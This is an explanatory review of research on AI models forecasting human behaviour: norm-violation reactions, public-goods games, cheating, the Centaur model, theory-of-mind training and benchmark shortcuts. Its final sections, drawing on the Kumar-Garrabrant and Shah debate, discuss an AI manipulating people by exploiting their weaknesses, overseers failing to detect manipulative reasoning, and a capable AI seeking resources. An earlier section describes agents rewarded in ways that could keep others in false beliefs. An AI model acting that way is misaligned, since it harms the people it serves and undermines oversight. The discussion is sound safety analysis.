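Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested whether models can predict how people will react when someone breaks a norm. They used 450 scenarios, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear, and asked 871 American raters how family and close friends, more distant acquaintances, and strangers would react. They put the same questions to six post-trained models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

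The raters mostly expected confrontation from people close to the offender and inaction from strangers:

| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the person |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Acquaintance or coworker | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

All six models predicted too much punishment, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. Their forecasts became less accurate as the observer became more distant, because the models often failed to predict that strangers would do nothing.

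When Rai and colleagues asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip to verbal confrontation, while the raters still favoured restraint. The raters did not approve of the models' harsher responses, so the models were not just predicting conduct that people approve of. Rai and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including training text that contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, and tuning that rewards decisive moral judgements. They tested only post-trained models, so their results can't separate these causes.

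The human answers are expectations, not observations of what anyone did. People often overestimate how readily others will enforce a norm. If these raters did, the models were even further from real conduct than the comparison suggests. Scenarios had as few as three raters each, and the raters often disagreed, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single scenario.

An assistant with this bias could give poor advice. If a user forgot a friend's birthday and asked how the friend would react, the assistant might predict gossip and a confrontation, and the user might avoid the friend for no reason.

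### Sharing and punishing in groups of agents

Some researchers now build groups of language-model agents to simulate societies. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In one game, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each player.

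Each contributed point therefore earns the group 1.6 points, but the contributor loses 0.6 points overall. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 points. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24. In experiments, people contribute about half of their points at first, but this drops to about 15% by the tenth round as contributors see others taking advantage of them.

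Eleven of the 12 models completed enough runs for Bin Tareaf to compare their contributions with people's. Eight of them contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did in the tenth. Seven models ended with higher contributions than they started with, three stayed the same and one declined. The one that declined, Qwen3 32B, started at only 15%, so none of the eight models that started like people went on to contribute less.

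A much simpler program did better. It contributed more when others did, a rule that psychologists and economists use to describe how people play this game. Its contributions fell from 48% of its points to 7%.

In another version of the game, players could punish one another after each round by giving up one point to take three from another player. This option raised contributions in the human experiment that Bin Tareaf uses as a benchmark, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison. The models that used the most points on punishment generally saw the largest falls, while two models never punished anyone and contributed the same as before.

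The pattern resembles Shapira's, since the models played like people at the start and less like them as the game went on. But Bin Tareaf measured how models play, not how they forecast people's play. He also didn't compare base and post-trained versions, so the results don't show whether post-training caused the change.

The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones may behave differently. Small changes to a prompt could also have large effects. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The human result on punishment comes from a single experiment, so it is a weaker standard than the decline in contributions, which many experiments have found.

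### Forecasts of lying and cheating

Forecasting how often people lie and cheat would be the most direct test of whether post-trained models can forecast conduct that people disapprove of. No published study seems to have scored models on forecasting how often people cheat, although there is plenty of human data for such a comparison.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a large review from 2019 that found cheating rates of about 50% across common laboratory tasks. The severity of cheating varies widely. In one well-known experiment, about 20% of people told the most profitable lie, but in two others only 2.5% and 3.5% did.

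Small changes to the situation can also greatly change how people behave. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people delegated a task to a machine. They cheated less when they had to give the machine explicit rules, while over 80% cheated when they only had to set it a goal. A model that had learned only that "about half of people cheat" would not predict this difference.

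Researchers could test a model's forecasts of lying without identifying individual liars. In a common task, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. If everyone is honest, about 17% will report a six. If 35% report a six, and everyone who rolled one reported it, then about 22% of those who rolled a different number must have lied and claimed a six. Researchers could ask a model to forecast the share of people who report a six, then compare its forecast with the actual share.

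People's own forecasts would provide a second comparison. Psychologists had reasons to expect these forecasts to err in either direction. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* explains that cynical people assume the worst to protect themselves, but that people also tend to believe what others tell them. In the study it describes, 8,126 participants overestimated other people's dishonesty by an average of 13.6 percentage points, according to the abstract that Human Progress reproduces.

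A language model could also overestimate or underestimate how often people cheat. A base model might learn people's cynicism from what they write, while post-training might push its forecasts towards the honest behaviour that raters approve of. These errors could cancel out, so an accurate forecast from a post-trained model would not show that it understood why people cheat. Testing the model before and after post-training in several situations would help to separate the two effects.

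Most existing research on language models and dishonesty addresses other questions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, GPT-4 judged how dishonest people's written instructions to a human or machine agent were. This tests whether a model can recognise an intention that someone has already put into words. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies lies by the models themselves. Each model is told that it has publicly announced a move in a game and how many other players have announced the same move. It then chooses whether to make that move.

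## Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

Marcel Binz's team at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, tuned a language model to match choices that people had made in psychology experiments, rather than to give responses that raters approve of. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) calls the result Centaur and presents it as a model of human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. If other language models misjudge people mainly because they were trained towards a different target, Centaur should predict human mistakes much better than they do.

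### Ten million choices as training data

The team transcribed 160 psychology experiments by hand into a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Some are bandit tasks, in which people repeatedly choose between slot machines whose payoffs they have to discover. Others test memory, learning or decision-making. Each transcript contains the instructions, followed by every choice one participant made during the session, in order.

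Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers left those parameters unchanged and trained small additions called low-rank adapters. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a table of numbers. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, the table has about 67 million entries. An adapter adds to this table the product of two smaller ones, 8,192 by 8 and 8 by 8,192, which have only about 131,000 entries in total. The adapters increased the whole model's parameter count by 0.15%, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

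Only the participants' responses counted towards the training score. The penalty for each response was the usual negative logarithm of the probability Centaur had given it. If a participant goes back to a machine that has paid badly, the penalty is 1.61 if Centaur gave that choice a 20% probability and 0.22 if it gave 80%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the choice was sensible, so a model that always predicts good choices scores badly whenever people make poor ones.

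### New participants and altered tasks

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average penalty was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and established cognitive models, which psychologists have developed for particular kinds of task, scored 0.56 (57%). The cognitive models included a version of prospect theory. Centaur predicted better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

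The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, but here each traditional model had a single set of parameters for everyone. It therefore couldn't allow for one participant learning faster than another, whereas Centaur can adjust its forecasts to each participant's earlier choices.

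Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average penalties in three of them. Lower is better, but penalties are comparable only within a row, because the tasks offer different numbers of answers.

| Task | New element | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | A story about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
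| Maggie's farm | Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | A kind of problem absent from Psych-101 | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

On Maggie's farm, the cognitive model did little better than giving each option an equal chance, which would score 1.10. The researchers had fitted it to a similar task with two options, so much of Centaur's lead came from the cognitive model's poor generalisation to three. Adding a third option was also a smaller change for Centaur than it sounds, because Psych-101 includes bandit tasks with more than three options. For logical reasoning, the only comparison is with Llama.

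### Instructions or patterns in past choices

An observer can often predict someone's next choice without knowing anything about the task. If a person has pressed the left button nine times in a row, they will probably press it again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur predicted better than the cognitive models even when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, it predicted poorly when they removed the record of past choices.

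In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They tried deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the choices, and replacing the instructions with a command to answer J every time. Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when only the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns.

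The misleading command is a weaker test than it looks, because the transcript below it still recorded the choices of a real participant who had never seen the command. Once the transcript shows someone pressing other keys, a good forecaster should stop predicting J, since that prediction assumes people are obeying a rule they are visibly breaking.

The test that left only people's choices is more damaging, because it shows that Centaur can make better forecasts than a psychological theory without any information about what people were choosing between. However, all three changes made Centaur's forecasts worse, so it must normally use some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

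*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) supports this milder reading. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101. In 27 experiments, they blanked out what participants saw and what their choices earned, but left the choices in place. The models lost 76% of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance. Shuffling the order of the trials in two experiments made no difference where the trials were independent, but it did where earlier responses determined which trial came next. Past choices alone therefore can't explain these models' accuracy, though Centaur might work differently.

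Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur on nine studies of how people understand computer code. Participants did tasks such as working out a short program's output or rating its readability. Centaur's forecasts were closer to their answers than Llama's, depended less on earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task. A shortcut based on past choices would produce the opposite pattern of dependence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns, however, that the training data may contain regularities that nobody has noticed.

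### Predicting one choice and simulating a whole session

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave nothing like a person when it makes all the choices itself. For example, a person might play a 100-round game with two slot machines, in which the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. The person notices after a few rounds and switches once. A program that always predicts "same as last time" will be right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it will never switch if it plays the game itself.

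Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game like this. It adapted to the change less than Llama did, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all, although it had predicted single choices better than Llama. The choices it predicted in this game came from a simulated learner, not from people.

The second test used human data from the horizon task, another game with two slot machines. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur's own play did not show this pattern.

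Binz and colleagues had reported a better result for the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur averaged 54.12 points, close to people's 52.78, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. The two teams used different measures, and similar totals can come from different patterns of choices. But the teams also disagree about exploration itself, and neither paper resolves that disagreement.

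How much this matters depends on the use. A driverless car can revise its forecast every time a pedestrian takes a step, so it mainly needs to predict the next step. A company that simulates a customer's choices over a year doesn't have the customer's real choices to correct the simulation with, so small errors can build up.

### Human limits

Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks people find difficult. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 news article from *Science*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually recall about seven. Bowers's team could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, far faster than any person. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that it lacks the most basic constraints of human thinking and that its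 developers never tested it severely.

The memory result is unsurprising because a language model has access to the whole prompt at every step. It should not lose a digit unless it learned to imitate forgetting from its training data.

The reaction-time result is compatible with the original paper, which reports that Centaur helps to predict how long people take. Centaur did not produce any response times in that analysis. People usually respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose, so Binz and colleagues used a separate equation, fitted to human data, to convert Centaur's uncertainty into times. Across nearly four million responses, this method accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's uncertainty and 77% using that of the cognitive models.

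### Prediction and explanation

Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue clock but works completely differently. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a finished theory, and their paper includes an example of how it could help.

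In that example, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. Some experts were more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, used the data to generate a rule: people pick the product that more experts like and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not, and found that people had chosen a product that fewer experts liked but a more reliable expert favoured.

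The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a compromise between trusting the best expert and counting all experts equally:

weight of an expert = σ × reliability weight + (1 − σ) × 1

The reliability weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and σ sets how much reliability matters. If only the most reliable expert likes product A, it scores 1 whatever σ is. If only the two least reliable experts like product B, it scores 0.375σ + 2(1 − σ). Product A scores higher when σ is above about 0.62, even though fewer experts like it. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new formula 71.7. The researchers used Centaur to find which predictable choices their theory was missing, but the theory itself did not come from Centaur.

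Centaur's authors do not seem to have published a direct reply to their critics. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's findings before publication. The closest thing to a reply is a 2026 paper, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, by three of Centaur's authors and several others, including Younes Strittmatter, who co-wrote the critique with Namazova. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues accept that Centaur differs from people in some ways, but argue that it can still help researchers choose between theories, as long as it resembles people in the respects on which the theories disagree.

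To test this, the researchers had an automated system design 50 experiments about choosing between products and run them on Centaur instead of people. After each pair of experiments, the system revised or replaced the weaker of two competing theories. The researchers then tested the final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people choosing an option were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two simple rules the search had started from. Theories from a similar search that used people throughout were off by about 13 points, but those theories had been developed on the same ten experiments.

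The result is encouraging, but the starting rules were easy to beat because both ignore the size of the differences between the products, which varied in the experiments. The task also closely resembled one in Psych-101.

### Learned corrections to classical theories

In 2021, Peterson and colleagues started from a classical theory and let a program learn only the parts that fit people badly, using the choices13k gambles. In one version, the theory still multiplied each outcome's utility by its probability and added up the results, but a neural network learned the shape of the utility curve from people's choices. They then loosened the theory's other assumptions in stages.

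According to Oh and Gobet's summary, the learned curve had the S shape of prospect theory, in which each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the last. A person with this curve would choose a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000, but would risk an even chance of losing $1,000 to avoid a sure loss of $500. A network with fewer constraints also captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. In particular, how much people valued an outcome depended on its context, which the theories had not formally described.

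Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to games that people play once, using about 90,000 decisions in 2,400 games. They found that people's ability to reason about the other player and choose a good reply varies from game to game, and is worse in more complex games. A noisily rational model with one value of β cannot represent this, because it leaves out how hard the best move is to find.

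Corrections like these cover far less behaviour than Centaur does, since a theory of gambles cannot predict how someone will do in a memory test. But an engineer can inspect them to see which assumption about people was wrong. Neither these corrections nor Centaur can show what people want, because better prediction alone cannot distinguish a preference from a mistake.

### Experiments unlike the training data

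Model size hardly matters on familiar experiments. When Oh and Gobet tested eight of their models on new participants in Psych-101 experiments, the average penalties all fell between 0.509 and 0.537. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. With larger adapters, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, could match it.

On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the larger ones did clearly better. Oh and Gobet also compared all 14 of their models with Qwen3 14B, the best model not trained on human choices. All 14 predicted better than Qwen3 on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the unfamiliar ones. Qwen3 was at least as large as any of them, so training on human choices may still have helped the smaller models, but for most of them it did not make up for the difference in size.

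Namazova and colleagues found a similar weakness in Centaur itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not part of Centaur's training, people have to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the sorting itself, it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule after a change and by losing track of a rule that was still correct. Training on human behaviour therefore does not guarantee that a model will make the same number or kinds of mistakes as people.

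Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the participants in Psych-101 come mostly from rich Western democracies, and that the dataset leaves out experiments that can't be expressed in text. Forecasts that are accurate for these participants may not be accurate for people elsewhere, or for decisions that depend on what someone sees, such as in a busy street.

Researchers can't easily predict when a situation will be too unfamiliar for a model. Adding a third option to Maggie's farm made the cognitive model's forecasts inaccurate but not Centaur's, yet Centaur could not handle an ordinary laboratory card-sorting test. Jagadish and colleagues recommend returning to human participants once experiments move away from the training data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) goes further, calling for continual checks against new human data whichever simulator researchers use.

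## Why modelling other minds is seldom the training goal

Centaur was trained to predict what people did, whether or not they chose well. Few AI systems have that training goal. Most learn some other task, and whatever they learn about people is a by-product.

### Training goals in common systems

| System | What training rewards | Where a model of people comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agent that learns by self-play | Winning or scoring points | The agent only has to predict copies of itself |
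| Chat model | Responses that raters prefer | It helps to know raters' tastes |
| Language model for mathematics or code | Answers that a program can check | Rarely |
| Base language model | Predicting the next word | Wherever a word depends on what someone thinks |
| Traffic forecaster | Predicting where road users will go | Throughout, but only for their movements |

Even training for conversation can reward a model for getting a result from the other person rather than for understanding them. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes a method for training a model on role-played social situations. A second language model scores the first partly on how far it achieved its goal. A model that talks a seller down to its target price can score well on that measure without understanding why the seller gave in.

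The premise that AI systems seldom learn to model people is therefore too broad. Predicting people was an explicit goal for traffic forecasters, Centaur and the programs that imitated players of *Overcooked* and *Diplomacy*. Training a system to infer what others believe, want and intend is rarer. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021), first presented at a workshop in 2019, notes that relatively few works in reinforcement learning had successfully combined theory of mind with decisions among several agents. Since 2025 a number of research teams have trained language models, mostly small ones, on theory-of-mind questions.

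### What predicting text already teaches

Modelling other minds may not need to be a separate training goal. Suppose a story says that Ana left her keys in a drawer and that her brother moved them to a cupboard while she was out. The next sentence begins, "She comes home and opens the". A model that tracks only the keys will predict "cupboard", while one that tracks what Ana knows will predict "drawer". Text is full of such cases, so learning to predict it rewards a model for keeping track of what people think.

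In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI that learns from human text and video to be much more likely to develop a model of people than one that learns in a computer-generated world.

However, the training signal may be weak, as it is for rare violations in traffic recordings. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on what a character believes, and understanding that belief raises the model's probability for the right word from 50% to 90%. Raising the probability of every word by one per cent of its value, through better grammar or spelling, would improve the average score 17 times as much. A large model that has already made these easier gains can still improve on the harder words.

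Models evidently learn something about how people behave from predicting text, since base models beat their post-trained versions at forecasting bargaining. But on the economic survey, base models did no better than assuming an even split. This knowledge is a by-product of training, so it can be useful and still fall well short of what direct training might achieve.

### Beliefs without an answer key

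To train a system to predict something, engineers need recorded answers to score its predictions against. A video shows whether a pedestrian stepped off the kerb, but not whether she had seen the car, so they can score a forecast of her movement but not a guess about what she believed.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to avoid this by training on behaviour alone. Their network, ToMnet, predicts what artificial agents in small grid worlds will do next. One part summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes, and another summarises the current episode so far. A third combines the two summaries to predict the agent's next move and which object it will eventually take. The researchers did not build in an assumption that agents choose well.

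ToMnet trains on many agents so that it can quickly predict a new one's behaviour. In the simplest test, each agent chose among five moves with fixed probabilities, whatever its surroundings. Most agents in one population strongly favoured a single move, while those in another were much more erratic. After seeing an agent move left once, an ideal forecaster would put the chance that it would move left again at about 96% in the first population but only 25% in the second. ToMnet came close to the ideal forecasts for whichever population it had trained on, and did worse on the other. Training on a mixture of the two solved this. Such a network could presumably learn to predict jaywalking too, but only if its training data contained enough jaywalkers.

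The best-known experiment adapts the Sally-Anne test, in which a child sees someone put an object away, watches another person move it, and says where the first person will look. In the ToMnet version, each agent preferred one object but had to visit another square first. When the agent reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent that could not see the swap usually headed back to where its object had been. ToMnet, which received the whole grid as input, predicted this.

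ToMnet made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a model can implicitly learn about false beliefs just by observing competent agents. A simpler explanation is that ToMnet learned that agents react to nearby objects and mostly ignore distant ones, which would be enough to pass this test. It also captured only roughly how far agents could see.

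To make ToMnet state an agent's beliefs explicitly, the researchers did need correct answers to train on, so they trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that this is unlikely to scale, because nobody has such access to other people's minds or could predict a person's beliefs about everything. People can report some of their own thoughts, but those reports may be biased.

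Most later work uses simulations, where the correct answers are available. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams of agents. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise intentions in *Overcooked*, such as picking up an onion, using labels from the game itself that wouldn't be available in a real kitchen.

### Paying agents to predict one another's beliefs

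A network that only watches others gains nothing from understanding them beyond a better forecast. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made such understanding part of the reward for agents that also had a task to do:

reward = task reward − λ × error in predicting the other agents' beliefs

λ sets how much the error costs. If λ is zero, the agent cares only about the task.

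One experiment uses a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two green agents get clues about which landmark is the target, and they score more when one of them is near it and a red agent is far from it. The red agent gets no clues, so it has to infer the target from how the green agents move. The green agents therefore have a reason to mislead it.

| Training | Green team's score | Red agent's score |
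|---|---|---|
| No explicit beliefs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Every agent forms beliefs about the game | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Green agents also earn a reward for predicting others' beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Red agent also earns a reward for predicting others' beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the additional reward did better, and the other side did worse. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary because they come from one simple game, with five training runs for each version. They also report each version at its best settings, which may favour the versions that have an extra setting, λ, to adjust.

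An agent can earn the reward for lower prediction error by understanding others better, but also by making their beliefs easier to predict, perhaps by communicating clearly or by keeping another agent stuck in the same false belief. The method also needs access to every agent's beliefs during training. Once trained, the agents don't need this access, so they could in principle play with people, but the experiment included no human players.

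### The appeal of assuming rationality

According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, researchers before ToMnet relied on hand-written models that treated other agents as noisily rational planners. Such a model takes one line of mathematics and requires no recordings of people. It is also often good enough, because someone driving home usually takes a sensible route, and an equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game is safe even if its opponent plays badly.

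An assumption that is simple to state can take a long time to compute with. If planning for one candidate goal takes a second and there are a thousand candidates, a single inference takes about 17 minutes. Rabinowitz and colleagues give this computing time as one reason for using a neural network, which does the slow work during training and then makes each forecast quickly.

They also argue that writing models by hand becomes impractical as behaviour gets more complex. A learned model, however, needs data. Rabinowitz and colleagues could generate as many artificial agents as they wanted, whereas Centaur's developers had to transcribe experiments by hand. An engineer with little data on people may reasonably start by assuming that they act rationally, provided that someone then tests the system on people who don't.

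### Tests that can be passed without understanding anyone

Developers often don't test their agents with people. A team that tested each self-play agent in *Overcooked* only with copies of itself would have seen no need for a human model.

Tests of theory of mind should expose the gap, but some of them can also be passed without theory of mind. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found serious shortcuts in four of the eight popular datasets they examined. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules for guessing the answers, then tested those rules on questions set aside for the purpose. They also checked whether superficial features, such as an answer's length, revealed which answer was correct.

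The worst benchmark was Hi-ToM, which contains stories about people who enter and leave rooms and move objects, with questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A simple rule, based on where the object was when one particular character left, gives the correct answer to 95% of the questions, and to 99% of those with three or four layers of belief.

This audit helps to explain an earlier failure. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on three theory-of-mind datasets, separately and in combination. They rewarded each correct answer and kept a fourth dataset, OpenToM, for testing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the models trained on a single dataset.

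| Training dataset | Same dataset, before training | Same dataset, after training | OpenToM, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 44.4 | 82.9 | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 27.0 | 91.5 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 |

The untrained model had already scored 59.2 on OpenToM, so almost nothing transferred. Training didn't transfer even when only the form of the question changed. A model that scored over 90% on yes-or-no questions about FANToM's conversations did no better than before training when it had to list which characters knew something.

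When Sarangi and Salam trained a model on Hi-ToM questions with up to three layers of belief, it got 73.3% of the one-layer questions right but 94.2% of the four-layer ones, which were not in its training. Reasoning about beliefs should get harder with each layer, so Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model had found a pattern in the stories. Zhong and colleagues later found a rule that works best on the questions with the most layers. All three training datasets are among the four with shortcuts.

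Zhong and colleagues trained a similar model on OpenToM, which had passed their audit, and rewarded it for reasoning its way to the right answer. Its score on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 89.1%. Its scores on two other datasets rose less. It gained 2.9 points on ToMATO, where it had started at 67.5%, and 9 points on ExploreToM, where it had started at 62%. ToMATO is the better test because ExploreToM is one of the datasets with shortcuts. Training directly on ToMATO raised the score there to 90%, so training on OpenToM produced only about an eighth of that gain.

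The skill carried over better to similar problems. A model trained on scenes in an apartment scored 83.3% on them and averaged 80.9% in five new settings, including ancient Egypt and outer space. The researchers also changed the right answers to some stories by rewriting them, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, this lowered the score of the model trained to reason first by about 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for a model trained to answer without reasoning first.

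Other 2026 work makes larger claims. *Social-R1* (2026) scores a model's whole chain of reasoning as well as its answer, and reports that a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones and generalised across eight benchmarks. *ZenGen* (2026) reports that training in stages, guided by a diagnosis of the model's weaknesses, strengthens social reasoning. Given Zhong's audit, such results are hard to interpret unless each benchmark has been checked for shortcuts.

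A model may also work out what someone thinks and then fail to use it to predict what they will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write short if-then rules that link what a character perceives to what the character does. This worked better than the other training and prompting methods it tested. A driverless car needs the same link, because recognising that the man at the kerb wants to catch his bus doesn't help if the car still predicts that he will walk to the crossing.

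These tests also focus on a narrow kind of error. Ana looks for her keys in the wrong place, but her choice is sensible given what she believes. The people who preferred a sure 3,000 pounds to the gamble knew all the facts, so a model could answer every false-belief question correctly and still mispredict their choice.

### What raters can check

Raters' approval is a poor way to teach an AI system to predict how people will behave. Suppose a user asks how a friend will react to a forgotten birthday. The rater can judge whether the answer sounds sensible and kind, but never sees how the friend reacts, so a plausible but wrong answer can still earn a high rating.

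Kumar and Garrabrant compare training for approval to studying past exam papers. If a student studies only the papers, higher scores increasingly reflect skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject. Approval training teaches a model about people, but mainly about what raters like. The argument is theoretical, though it fits the finding that post-trained models forecast bargaining badly.

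Developers could avoid the problem by rewarding forecasts that can be checked against real events. They already do something similar for mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer. For negotiations, they could check forecasts against records of past ones. Centaur shows that this kind of training is possible, so the obstacle is a shortage of suitable records rather than the raters.

### Helping and manipulating with the same forecast

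A phone that can predict when its owner will give in to temptation could switch itself off beforehand, or it could show an advertisement at that moment. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that research on theory of mind might help people build manipulative systems, but they published their code anyway. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant complained that even practical safety research almost always relied on human models. The risk of manipulation is therefore a better argument for leaving human models out than an explanation of why developers do so.

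Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on making advanced AI safe without human models, a term they also use for models of what people approve of. They don't claim their case is decisive, and Rohin Shah answered most of it point by point.

Modelling people can make an AI's work harder to audit. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and experts find the design convincing. The design is probably good if the AI knows nothing about people, but it may only look good if the AI has a detailed model of what people find convincing. Shah agreed that independent checks are valuable, but thought it mattered much more to build a system with the right aims. He added that a system whose work satisfies people's preferences must already contain some information about those preferences.

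A programming error could do more harm in a system that knows what people value. In an extreme case, a misplaced minus sign would make it pursue the opposite. Shah found this unconvincing because it assumes that engineers will install a fixed mathematical goal that nobody can later correct. He accepted the related point that a system with a good model of people needs only a small change to start manipulating them by exploiting their weaknesses.

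If an AI cares about what people value, someone could extort it by threatening those things. Shah replied that an AI that doesn't care about what people value would be worse.

A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might contain something that pursues its own goals. Shah thought people would soon end such suffering if AI development otherwise went well. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves consider the added risk of unwanted goals small.

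### Whether anyone could build such a system

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is difficult to do without human models. People usually explain what they want only vaguely, and a system with no model of them has little information for working out the rest. Even a puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. Solving a problem in pure mathematics or manufacturing also doesn't teach a system how to use the solution for anyone's benefit.

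Shah's main objection was feasibility. In a later conversation with Garrabrant, he pointed to AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, as evidence that AI can do some excellent science without modelling people. But he doubted that a system could learn to reason well about science in general without learning from human reasoning, because it would have to rediscover what people could have taught it.

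Garrabrant had by then found a reason he considered stronger than those in the essay. He thought overseers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but would find it far harder to tell whether its thoughts about people are innocent or manipulative. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative thinking alone.

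Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and the ban would rule out a kind he valued, in which people judge how a system reasons as well as what it produces. Those judgements teach the system about people, but without them it may reach good answers by methods nobody understands. He also thought the ban would be safest for systems only somewhat more capable than people. A far more capable system with goals of its own might seek resources, discover that people control them, and quickly learn how people think.

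They agreed that the risk depends on the task. Shah would rather see developers apply AI to physics and engineering than to sales and marketing, where success depends on influencing people. Developers of driverless cars and household robots don't have that choice, because their machines have to work among people. A car that planned for the worst case instead of modelling people would hardly move in a crowd. Kumar and Garrabrant advise designers to decide early whether to model humans, since it is worth doing either very well or not at all.
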